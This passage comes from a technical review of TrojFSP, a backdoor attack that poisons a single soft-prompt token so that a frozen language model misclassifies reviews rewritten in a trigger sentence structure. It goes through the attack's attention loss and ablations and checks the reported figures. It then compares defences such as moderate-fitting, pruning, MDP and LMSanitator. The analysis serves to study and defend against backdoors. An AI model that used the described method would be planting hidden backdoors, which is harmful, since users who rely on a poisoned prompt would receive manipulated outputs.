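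| A 21st token added to the complete clean prompt | 1,024 | The attacker needn't overwrite any clean token |
| All 20 tokens, with a penalty for moving away from the clean prompt | 20,480 | Staying close matters more than training few numbers |
| All 20 tokens, with training stopped early | 20,480 | Training for less time is enough |

Zheng and colleagues report none of them. They cite the token-count test to support choosing the lowest-scoring token, but that test varies only how many tokens the attacker poisons, not which ones. A single token also didn't give the highest attack success in that test, since three of the settings with more poisoned tokens reached 100%.

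Early stopping deserves particular attention because the length of training can change how well a backdoor generalises. *BadLingual* (2025) studies backdoors whose trigger is the language of the input. After too many training steps, these backdoors carried over less well to other tasks, which the paper calls "backdoor overfitting". The limit may have been below 500 steps for French, but it was above 2,000 for German and Italian. *BadLingual* does not study soft prompts, and a new task is a bigger change than a new review, but the result is a reason to check whether the one-token prompt does better only because it fits its examples more slowly.

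### Making attention depend on the trigger

A transformer mixes information between positions through attention. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, and within a head each position *i* receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

The weight *a_ij* is the attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. Zheng and colleagues trained a backdoored prompt without any special term and found that it received about the same attention on clean and triggered reviews. They argue that the prompt gets too much attention on clean reviews, which lowers clean accuracy, and too little on triggered ones, which lowers attack success.

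A toy model shows why a difference in attention would help. Suppose that everything except the poisoned token pushes the answer towards "positive" with strength 1, while the poisoned token pushes it towards "negative" with strength 2. If the poisoned token receives a share *a* of the attention, the margin in favour of "positive" is

$$(1-a)\cdot 1 - a\cdot 2 = 1 - 3a$$

With *a* = 0.3 on every review, the margin is always 0.1, so the trigger has no effect and the clean answer is barely correct. If *a* is instead 0.1 on clean reviews and 0.6 on triggered ones, with the token's own push unchanged, the margins are 0.7 and −0.8, and both answers are what the attacker wants.

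Earlier work had linked attention to backdoors triggered by a word. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that some heads in backdoored BERT models shift their attention to the trigger word regardless of the context. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) used this finding to design a training loss that strengthens attention to the trigger words in randomly chosen heads in each layer. The loss does not apply to clean inputs.

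The trigger in TrojFSP is a sentence structure, so there is no single word for the heads to favour. Zheng and colleagues act on the attention involving the poisoned prompt token instead. Because this token is always present, they need one part of the loss for clean reviews and another for triggered ones. In outline, and apart from any scaling constant, the term is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h,l}\left[\max_i a_i^{h,l}(\text{clean}) - \max_i a_i^{h,l}(\text{triggered})\right]$$

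where *a_i* is the attention from word *i* of the review to the poisoned token, in head *h* of layer *l*. Lowering this term reduces the largest attention on clean reviews and increases it on triggered ones. The attacker minimises *L* + *λL*_attn, where *L* is the reweighted loss from before and *λ* sets the strength of the new term.

The paper's phrase "the attention of the poisoned prompt" on the input could mean attention from the prompt token to the words or from the words to the prompt token. Only the second reading makes sense for GPT-J, which processes text from left to right, so a prompt token at the front can't attend to the review that follows it. At each layer, the token's internal vector is therefore the same for every review, and a trigger can only change how strongly later positions attend to the token.

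The frozen model limits what the term can achieve. Each attention weight depends on how well a vector computed at the word's position matches one computed at the prompt token's position. Training can change the prompt token but not how the model's heads process a given word, so the attention can depend on sentence structure only in heads that already respond to structure in some way. In the first layer, the word's vector depends only on the word and its position, so most of the useful differences in attention probably arise in later layers.

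### The largest value or the sum

The term uses the largest attention value (the infinity norm) instead of the sum. Zheng and colleagues argue that a sum can be small even when one word attends strongly to the poisoned token. Here are invented values for two clean reviews of five words each. Each value is one word's attention to the poisoned token, so a row need not add up to 1.

| Clean review | Attention from each word | Largest value | Sum |
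| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The sum penalises B more than A, although none of B's words attends strongly to the token. The largest value penalises A four times as much as B. If a single strongly attending word can spoil the classification, the largest value is the better measure of harm.

Cutting A's 0.60 to 0.50 lowers both the sum and the largest value by 0.10, so the sum also reflects the large weight. Cutting another word's weight from 0.01 to zero lowers the sum slightly but doesn't change the largest value. Lowering four of B's weights doesn't change the largest value either if the fifth stays at 0.15, even though five moderate weights could together disturb the result as much as one large one.

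On triggered reviews, using the largest attention value could work against the attacker. If patterns A and B came from triggered reviews, A would get the higher reward because one of its words attends strongly to the token, but that word might have little influence on the blank, where RoBERTa makes its prediction. Pattern B spreads the token's influence more widely but would get only a quarter of the reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that using the sum instead would not improve the attack, but they report no run that uses it.

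Attention is also an incomplete measure of influence, because each attention weight multiplies a vector **v**. If training halves the attention to a token and doubles its vector, the token contributes as much as before. Zheng and colleagues plot attention only for the attack without the term, so their evidence that the term works is limited to the two scores.

### How much weight to give the term

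They varied *λ* on SST-2 with one poisoned token and RoBERTa-large.

| Weight *λ* | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.8 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 77.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 | 77.1 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 77.3 | 98.8 |

The last step of the ablation is the row for *λ* = 1, the paper's default. Clean accuracy rises by 2.4 points, to 0.6 points below the unpoisoned prompt's. Attack success rises by 5.8 points, which reduces the share of failed attacks from 6.5% to 0.7%.

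Zheng and colleagues describe *λ* = 1 as giving the highest overall scores, though attack success is 0.1 points higher at 1.5. Any weight from 1 to 2 works about equally well. An attacker with 32 validation reviews could not tell these settings apart, since each review changes a score by about three points.

The gain in clean accuracy is less certain than the gain from training one token. With the same assumed spread as before, 2.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors. All four settings with the term beat the setting without it, but they share that single baseline, so if the result at *λ* = 0 happened to come out a point or two low, all four would appear to improve accuracy.

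### Which component protects which score

The ablation adds selective token poisoning before the attention term, and the effect attributed to each depends on this order. The token-count test allows a comparison of both orders because it apparently includes the attention term. With 20 poisoned tokens, it gives 64.2% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. The table shows how many points each change adds with and without the other.

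| Change | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train 1 token instead of 20, without the attention term | +6.8 | +12.1 |
| Train 1 token instead of 20, with the attention term | +13.3 | −0.7 |
| Add the attention term, 20 tokens | −4.1 | +18.6 |
| Add the attention term, 1 token | +2.4 | +5.8 |

Training one token (selective token poisoning) raises clean accuracy and the attention term raises attack success, whichever is added first. Averaged over the two orders, training one token adds about 10 points of clean accuracy and 6 of attack success, while the attention term adds about 12 points of attack success and lowers clean accuracy by about one. So selective token poisoning mainly protects clean accuracy, and the attention term mainly makes the backdoor succeed. In the order the ablation uses, however, selective token poisoning looks more important for attack success,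 adding 12.1 points against the attention term's 5.8.

Some of the 18.6-point gain may not come from the trigger, since a prompt with a clean accuracy of 64.2% may label many positive reviews negative even when the trigger is absent.

The attention term lowers clean accuracy with 20 poisoned tokens and raises it with one, possibly because of how much of the prompt it affects. When all 20 tokens are poisoned, the term reduces attention to the entire prompt on clean reviews, leaving little to adapt the model to the task except the bare template, in which "is" and a blank follow the review. When only one is poisoned, the term reduces attention to that token alone, and the 19 clean tokens can still adapt the model to the task. If this explanation is right, selective token poisoning helps because it preserves these clean tokens, not only because it trains fewer parameters.

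This explanation would be more plausible if the model scored about 64% with the bare template and no soft prompt, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that accuracy. The 4.1-point loss also comes from comparing two tables from separate tests, neither of which includes a spread, so some other difference between the tests could account for part of it.

### Five data sets and three models

The complete method's attack success remains high on other tasks and models. Zheng and colleagues used data sets of film reviews (SST-2, MR and SST-5), as well as Twitter posts for toxicity detection and LingSpam for spam detection. T5-base is a small member of the T5 family, and GPT-J has 6 billion parameters. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

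| Model | Data set | Attack success | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | 99.3 (0.6) | 78.1 (2.2) | 77.5 (2.6) |
| RoBERTa-large | MR | 97.3 (1.9) | 76.2 (2.9) | 75.5 (1.8) |
| RoBERTa-large | Twitter | 99.2 (0.4) | 80.3 (2.5) | 79.0 (2.6) |
| RoBERTa-large | LingSpam | 98.2 (1.2) | 88.0 (1.7) | 87.1 (1.5) |
| RoBERTa-large | SST-5 | 98.3 (1.8) | 33.1 (1.5) | 32.6 (1.6) |
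| T5-base | SST-2 | 99.6 (0.2) | 81.0 (1.9) | 79.7 (2.4) |
| T5-base | MR | 98.4 (1.0) | 77.9 (2.3) | 76.2 (2.6) |
| T5-base | Twitter | 99.4 (0.3) | 80.9 (1.3) | 79.7 (1.4) |
| T5-base | LingSpam | 97.9 (0.9) | 87.2 (1.9) | 86.8 (1.7) |
| T5-base | SST-5 | 97.3 (1.5) | 33.3 (1.6) | 32.8 (1.8) |
| GPT-J | SST-2 | 98.6 (3.1) | 75.5 (3.1) | 73.2 (3.0) |
| GPT-J | MR | 99.2 (0.4) | 75.4 (3.9) | 73.8 (3.2) |
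| GPT-J | Twitter | 98.9 (1.7) | 78.8 (3.9) | 76.1 (4.3) |
| GPT-J | LingSpam | 99.9 (0.3) | 91.6 (2.2) | 88.5 (3.1) |
| GPT-J | SST-5 | 98.1 (2.9) | 36.2 (2.6) | 34.0 (2.9) |

The paper doesn't define the number in brackets, which is probably a standard deviation. If so, GPT-J's attack success on SST-2 was uneven across the five runs, averaging 98.6% with a standard deviation of 3.1. Since no run can exceed 100%, one run must have scored about 93% and the others close to 100%. The paper also doesn't specify whether each run drew a new 16 examples per class. If all five used the same examples, the spread would understate how much the result depends on the sample.

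The backdoor probably reduces clean accuracy slightly, since accuracy fell in all 15 combinations, by an average of 1.4 points. The loss in any single combination is hard to distinguish from chance. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, for example, it is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5.

Clean accuracy fell most for GPT-J, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 for RoBERTa-large and 1.0 for T5-base. One token has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, 1,024 in RoBERTa-large and 768 in T5-base. On SST-2, poisoning two RoBERTa tokens (2,048 numbers) lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, and poisoning eight (8,192 numbers) lowered it by 2.9. GPT-J's drop on SST-2 was between these, at 2.3 points. This fits the idea that training more numbers lowers clean accuracy more, but the models differ in so many other ways that the agreement could be a coincidence.

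On SST-5, a small drop in accuracy can be a sizeable share of what the prompt has learned. Random guessing would score about 20%, so GPT-J's fall from 36.2% to 34.0% removes about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. The task is also hard for better-trained systems, though less so. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on backdoors in pre-trained models, lists 52.0% for an unpoisoned model.

*Patronus* also reports how often an unpoisoned model assigns triggered inputs to the target class, the same control that Du and colleagues ran with a clean prompt. With the *Patronus* triggers, the rate was 8.0% on SST-2 and 25.3% on SST-5. TrojFSP's results don't include this control, and its rate could be higher. An unpoisoned soft prompt already misclassifies 22% of ordinary SST-2 reviews, and adding TrojFSP's trigger means rephrasing the whole review, which may make its sentiment less clear.

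### Discrepancies and replications

Some of the paper's figures and claims don't agree. On MR with RoBERTa-large, the main results and the comparison with earlier attacks differ not only in clean accuracy (75.5% and 73.1%) but also in attack success (97.3% and 98.2%). The SST-2 and SST-5 figures are the same in both places, so the MR row may come from an older set of runs. The choice matters, since the loss of clean accuracy on MR is 0.7 points with the higher figure and 3.1 with the lower one. With the lower figure, TrojFSP is also less than a point ahead of PromptAttack in clean accuracy. (The paper cites two different works under the name PromptAttack, one in its introduction and one in its results, which makes it unclear which of them it reran.)

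The abstract claims an attack success of over 99% across models and data sets, but only 6 of the 15 results exceed 99%. The average is 98.6%, so the overstatement is small. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that, across various models and tasks, TrojFSP improves on earlier attacks by 9 to 48 points in attack success and 4 to 9 points in clean accuracy. Those ranges match only the SST-2 results. On SST-5, TrojFSP leads PromptAttack by 1.9 points in clean accuracy and Poisoned Prompt Tuning by about six points in attack success. The comparison with earlier attacks uses only RoBERTa-large.

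No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites the TrojFSP paper, which is not the same as testing its results. Recent work on related attacks mostly uses other settings. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, for example, considers sentiment analysis with BERT models that the attacker trains on the full poisoned data set, not a soft prompt in front of a frozen model. The missing controls should be fairly easy to run, because Zheng and colleagues released their code when the paper appeared at NAACL in June 2024 and their experiments needed only two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

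## Whether limiting the fit removes a backdoor

TrojFSP limits overfitting to make a backdoor work better. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, instead limit fitting to stop a model from learning a backdoor. In their setting, a defender trains a model on a poisoned data set that an attacker has published. They argue that the model learns the main task before it learns the trigger. A defender who restricts training enough should therefore get an accurate model that mostly ignores the trigger.

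### The task first, then the trigger

Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on full data sets and recorded clean accuracy and attack success during training. On SST-2 with word triggers, clean accuracy rose first and attack success followed. They call the early period moderate-fitting and the later one overfitting. During the early period, the model's internal vectors for triggered negative reviews almost overlapped those for ordinary negative reviews. Later, the vectors for triggered reviews formed separate clusters, one for each of the four trigger words.

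A test without a backdoor gave a similar result. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles, and the model had to sort the news articles by topic. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 91.9% on the reviews, but from 93.1% to 69.1% on the news articles. Restricting training seems to make the model worse at learning whatever is rare in the data, which in most poisoned data sets includes the trigger.

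They restricted training by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate, or a narrow bottleneck in a small network that generates the trainable weights. The table gives SST-2 results for two kinds of trigger, an inserted sentence and a rewriting of the review in biblical style. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Restriction | Inserted sentence (%) | Biblical style (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
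| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.6 / 100.0 | 94.7 / 86.0 |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.8 / 42.2 | 91.4 / 60.9 |
| 10 epochs | 94.9 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 86.2 |
| 1 epoch | 90.8 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 61.8 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.8 / 100.0 | 94.2 / 86.2 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.6 / 60.8 | 91.8 / 42.2 |

Word triggers were easier to suppress than triggers based on sentence structure, like TrojFSP's. With adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success of word triggers from 97.2% to 8.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. The lowest attack success for structural triggers on SST-2 was 42.1%. On the news data set AG News, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate hardly reduced their success. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes on awkwardly rewritten text, but the main results don't include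 an unpoisoned model for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues describe the bottleneck as reducing the model's capacity, but it may only slow training down. Let **i** be the vector in the bottleneck and *V* the list of all the trainable weights, which the network produces as *V* = *W***i**. Training also adjusts *W*. Even if **i** is a single number, *W* has a separate entry for every weight, so training can still reach any *V*. With plain gradient descent and **i** held fixed, one step changes the weights by

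$$\Delta V = -\alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{i} \rVert^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial V}$$

where *α* is the learning rate. A bottleneck of 32 numbers of similar size would make this step 32 times as large as a bottleneck of one. All three restrictions may therefore work by stopping the model before it has fitted the poisoned examples. That would explain why a small number of parameters is no protection in itself. TrojFSP trains only 1,024 numbers and reaches 93.5% attack success even without its attention term.

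### Poisoning half of a 16-example class

The order of learning should depend on how rare the trigger is. With the bottleneck at 1, raising the share of poisoned examples from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the success rate of word triggers only from 10.2% to 14.5%. For structural triggers, raising the share from 10% to 20% increased the success rate from 42.1% to 65.9%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test shares above 20%. In the 16-shot example, the 8 triggered copies make up 20% of the 40 training examples, or 25% of their total weight after TrojFSP's reweighting.

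A toy model shows how much this could matter. Take a linear classifier that starts with no preference, and let triggered examples have a share *π* of the weight. Let *a* be the strength of the sentiment feature and *b* that of the trigger. Every triggered example has positive content and a negative label, so it cancels part of what the clean examples teach about sentiment. After one small step, sentiment moves the score of a positive review up in proportion to (1 − 2*π*)*a*², and the trigger moves it down in proportion to *πb*². The backdoor works from the first step if

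$$\frac{b}{a} > \sqrt{\frac{1-2\pi}{\pi}}$$

| Weight of triggered examples | Strength the trigger needs, relative to sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 1.4 |

With few triggered examples, only a very conspicuous trigger could outweigh sentiment from the start. If 25% of the examples were triggered, a trigger slightly stronger than sentiment would be enough, and there might be no early period in which the model knows the task but not the trigger. The resistance of CLIP prompts to random label errors helps little here, because a trigger makes the errors consistent. It is unknown whether the two stages occur in 16-shot prompt tuning, because Zheng and colleagues plot only the losses during training. Plotting clean accuracy and attack success after every epoch would show whether they do.

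Even if the stages exist, a few-shot defender would have trouble finding the boundary between them. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure attack success and have to decide when to stop from clean accuracy alone. In the inserted-sentence test, going from two epochs to one cut attack success from 87.0% to 35.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. In a validation set of 32 reviews, that 2.2-point drop is less than one review.

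### Evidence for a different order

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, found that the backdoor converges faster than the task. They trained BERT-base on poisoned SST-2 and separated the model's behaviour into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, where frequency means how sharply the output changes with the input. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency behaviour first, and a backdoor is mostly low-frequency because all triggered inputs get the same answer.

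The two findings may be compatible. Wu and colleagues found that the error on triggered inputs fluctuated at first and then fell quickly, while the error on clean inputs declined gradually. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, which can be high well before the model is confident or has learned the hard reviews. So the model could start learning the task before the backdoor and still finish learning the backdoor sooner. The studies also used different models. If a backdoor does develop that quickly once it starts, the defender has little time to stop training.

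Wu and colleagues also tested whether training fewer parameters is enough to prevent the backdoor. They tried LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning is the closest of the three to a soft prompt, and trains vectors that enter every attention layer. The table gives attack success on SST-2 with BERT-base, and clean accuracy averaged over the four attacks.

| Training | Word | Sentence | Structure | Style | Clean accuracy |
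| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 77.2 | 91.3 |
| LoRA | 65.6 | 96.2 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 88.9 |
| Adapters | 55.3 | 87.8 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 87.0 |
| Prefix-tuning | 86.7 | 99.9 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 89.6 |
| MuScleLoRA | 12.9 | 19.0 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 87.2 |

Prefix-tuning gave less protection than LoRA or adapters against all four triggers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reducing capacity requires carefully chosen settings for each attack and still works poorly against complex triggers such as sentence structure. On SST-2, though, the inserted sentence was harder to suppress than the structural trigger. On AG News, attack success stayed near 100% for both triggers with LoRA.

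MuScleLoRA, their own method, adds two things to LoRA. It rescales part of the model's computation to speed up learning of the clean task, and it steers training with a few dozen clean examples. If **g** is the gradient from possibly poisoned data and **g**_c the gradient from the clean examples, the steered gradient is

$$\mathbf{g}_a = \frac{\lvert \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}_c \rvert}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_c \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}_c$$

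This always points in the clean direction, even when the two gradients conflict. Training starts with **g**_a alone and gradually mixes in more of **g**. Without the steering, attack success for the inserted sentence rose from 19.0% to 75.2%, which means much of the protection comes from the clean examples rather than from limited capacity. The method also worked on Llama-2-7B, where attack success ranged from 10.6% to 39.0%.

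A method that needs a few dozen trustworthy labelled examples is less useful in few-shot work, because that is as much data as the whole 16-shot training set. A defender who has those examples could train on them alone and discard the poisoned data.

### Who controls the training

Much of the apparent conflict between TrojFSP and moderate-fitting comes from different assumptions about who trains the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' defender can choose the number of epochs and the learning rate. In TrojFSP, the attacker makes those choices, knows the trigger, and can keep training until the backdoor works. The user receives the finished prompt and so cannot stop its training early.

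The starting point is also different. In moderate-fitting, the model has to learn the task and the trigger from the same poisoned data. TrojFSP starts from a soft prompt that already performs the task, so the first stage is over before poisoning begins. Suppose this prompt gives the correct label a probability of 95% on every clean training review, and still gives "positive" 95% on the triggered copies, which now have the label "negative". Each clean review then pushes on the model's score with a strength of 0.05 and each triggered one with 0.95. With TrojFSP's weights, the totals are

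$$24 \times 0.05 = 1.2 \quad \text{(clean)}, \qquad 8 \times 0.95 = 7.6 \quad \text{(triggered)}$$

The triggered reviews supply 86% of the training signal, so even a short training run would mostly reinforce the backdoor. Training a single token therefore limits the loss of clean accuracy but does little to weaken the backdoor.

Users who train their own prompt on examples poisoned by an outsider are in the position that Zhu and colleagues describe, and could try their restrictions. With only 32 reviews, they could also check the labels by hand.

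### A backdoor in the frozen model

A prompt trained on clean data can still inherit a backdoor from the model. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) used IMDB film reviews to plant backdoors in the weights of three models, then adapted the models to clean SST-2 data by training either all the weights or only a soft prompt. The table shows how often the triggers still worked.

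| Model | Trigger | All weights trained (%) | Soft prompt trained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Word | 77.6 | 98.8 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| BERT | Structure | 67.9 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 97.8 |
| RoBERTa | Structure | 58.5 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA | Word | 33.7 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA | Structure | 47.2 | 95.1 |

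With a soft prompt, word and sentence triggers succeeded 99.4% of the time on average, and structural triggers 89.0%. When the attacker poisoned the model with SST-2 data instead, structural triggers also succeeded at least 97% of the time after prompt tuning.

Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them does not directly teach the model to ignore the trigger, whether the training updates all the weights or only the prompt. Training all the weights weakens the backdoor as a side effect, because the weights that link the trigger to the target class change while the model learns the task. Prompt tuning changes only the prompt *P* and keeps the poisoned weights *θ*\* fixed, so the output for a triggered review is *f*(*x* ⊕ *τ*; *P*, *θ*\*). The trigger keeps working unless the new prompt happens to interfere with it.

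Training more vectors can interfere more with a backdoor. On RoBERTa, attack success averaged 90.4% with P-tuning, which trains vectors at the input, but 58.8% with P-tuning v2, which trains them at every layer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to forgetting. Since P-tuning v2 also freezes the original weights, the new vectors more likely suppress the backdoor than erase it. Limiting the fit would be the wrong remedy in this case, because a prompt that changes less also interferes less with the backdoor.

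Zhao and colleagues don't describe their tests as few-shot. With very little data, training all the weights may not help much either. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that when all the weights were trained, backdoors faded as the training set grew, but under prompt tuning they persisted.

Zhao and colleagues detect triggered inputs by training a second copy of the poisoned model on examples with random labels. The copy should have low confidence on clean inputs but high confidence on triggered ones, so the defence rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 70%. For soft prompts on RoBERTa, this cut the success rate of word triggers from 100% to zero and that of structural triggers from 80.6% to 10.9%. On LLaMA, structural triggers still succeeded 50.2% of the time. Overfitting could undermine this defence in a few-shot setting, because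 a soft prompt can memorise 32 random labels and might then have high confidence on clean reviews too.

### Pruning the poisoned token

When the prompt is poisoned but the model is clean, Zheng and colleagues propose removing the prompt's least important tokens. They assume that the defender already suspects a backdoor.

| Model | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
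| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.5 | 73.7 | 99.3 | 40.9 |
| T5-base | 79.7 | 75.9 | 99.6 | 53.1 |

They take the remaining success rates as evidence that the attack largely survives pruning. But the pruned RoBERTa-large prompt misclassifies 26.3% of clean reviews. If those errors are evenly split between the classes, 26.3% of positive reviews would get the negative label without any trigger, and the trigger would account for about 15 percentage points of the success rate. The same calculation gives 29 points for T5-base.

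Zheng and colleagues say pruning only partly worked because a token's importance varies with the input, so the defender may remove the wrong one. The figures are consistent with this explanation. If removing the poisoned token disabled the backdoor completely and removing other tokens did nothing, pruning would have to remove the poisoned token about 80% of the time on RoBERTa-large and 60% on T5-base. This is only a rough check, because they don't report how many tokens they removed or how the results varied between runs.

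The attack should make the poisoned token fairly easy to find. TrojFSP chooses a token with little influence on clean reviews, and the attention term then reduces the attention that token receives on those reviews. A defender who scores tokens on clean examples would probably also rank it low, although a ranking from only 32 examples would be noisy.

A suspicious user could also discard the whole prompt, since the untrained hand-written prompt reaches 83.6% accuracy on SST-2, which is higher than the poisoned prompt's accuracy before or after pruning.

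### Checking inputs by masking words

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) proposes MDP (masking-differential prompting), which checks inputs for triggers while the model is in use. If a single word causes the model to predict the target class, hiding that word should change the output a lot. The output for a clean review usually depends less on any one word.

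MDP uses the few labelled examples as reference points. For each example and for the new review, it records the probability the model assigns to every vocabulary word at the blank. It then ranks the examples by how similar their probabilities are to the new review's, hides a random word of the review, and ranks them again. After repeating this with different hidden words, it rejects the review if the agreement between rankings varies too much.

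The paper argues that this puts the attacker in a dilemma. In a simplified version, suppose a review has *n* words, one of them the trigger, and hiding the trigger shifts the output by *Δ* while hiding any other word has no effect. Over all *n* ways of hiding one word, the standard deviation of the shift is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}\,\lvert \Delta \rvert$$

For a 16-word review, about the average length in SST-2, this is 0.24|*Δ*|. An attacker can escape detection by making *Δ* small, but then the trigger has little effect.

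The tests use RoBERTa-large, DART and 16 examples per class. The attacker planted the backdoors in the model using the full training set. On SST-2, averaged over five attacks, MDP let through 2.2% of triggered inputs, while three older detectors, ONION, RAP and STRIP, let through 17.8%, 51.0% and 81.8%. ONION had a lower rate than MDP in three of the 25 combinations of attack and data set, although the paper states that MDP had the lowest rate in all of them. When MDP used only the variation in the model's confidence, without the reference examples, it let through 25 to 73% of triggered inputs on SST-2.

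MDP's threshold is meant to reject 5% of the clean training examples, which is one or two reviews out of 32. With a threshold that depends on so few reviews, rejection rates on test data should vary widely, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points for a single training sample, or two after averaging over five samples. Yet 22 of the 25 reported rates lie between 4.4% and 5.4%. This consistency suggests the threshold may have been set with more data, in which case the results are somewhat better than a real few-shot user would get.

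None of the five attacks uses sentence structure as its trigger or hides the backdoor in the prompt. Masking one word of a TrojFSP review would leave most of the structure intact, so *Δ* could be small even though the trigger works. The unpoisoned soft prompt misclassifies 22% of SST-2 reviews, and a model whose predictions are so often uncertain may also change its output sharply when words are masked in clean inputs.

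### Searching the model's outputs

LMSanitator looks for backdoors that an attacker planted in a model without knowing what task it would be used for. Such backdoors make every triggered input produce nearly the same output vector, whatever the rest of the text contains. The defender inserts trainable vectors into ordinary sentences and tries to adjust these vectors so that the outputs move far from their usual positions and close to each other. If this works, the model probably has a backdoor.

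The defender can then compare the signs of each new output vector with those of the vectors found in the search, and treat an input as triggered if at least 80% match. With 1,024 independent random signs, about 512 would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 16, so a clean input would almost never reach the required 820. The signs in real outputs aren't independent, but the margin is large. LMSanitator then removes words until the match disappears, so that the model can still classify the input.

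Wei and colleagues tested 960 models, half of them clean, and classified 92.8% correctly. In a separate test, they found 239 of 252 planted backdoors. Attack success fell below 1% in most cases. The search needs about 2,000 clean sentences, far more than 32, but the sentences don't need task labels and are easy to collect. Freezing the model helps this defence because the suspicious outputs stay almost the same after prompt tuning.

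LMSanitator would not find TrojFSP by inspecting the model, because the model contains no backdoor. Wei and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks that depend on a soft prompt supplied by the attacker, which they consider unrealistic because users can easily train a prompt themselves. Zheng and colleagues' threat model for TrojFSP assumes that some users will pay a provider to train one.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

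No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether early stopping, pruning or masking removes a backdoor from a 16-shot soft prompt on a frozen language model. Neither *Patronus* nor *CLIP-Inspector* involves a fixed text prompt that an attacker trained on a few relabelled reviews.

In federated prompt learning, several participants train copies of a prompt on private data, and a server combines them. The server can't make a malicious participant stop early or use a lower learning rate, but it can limit how much each copy changes the shared prompt. Such a limit might not stop a backdoor, because TrojFSP needs to change the prompt only slightly.
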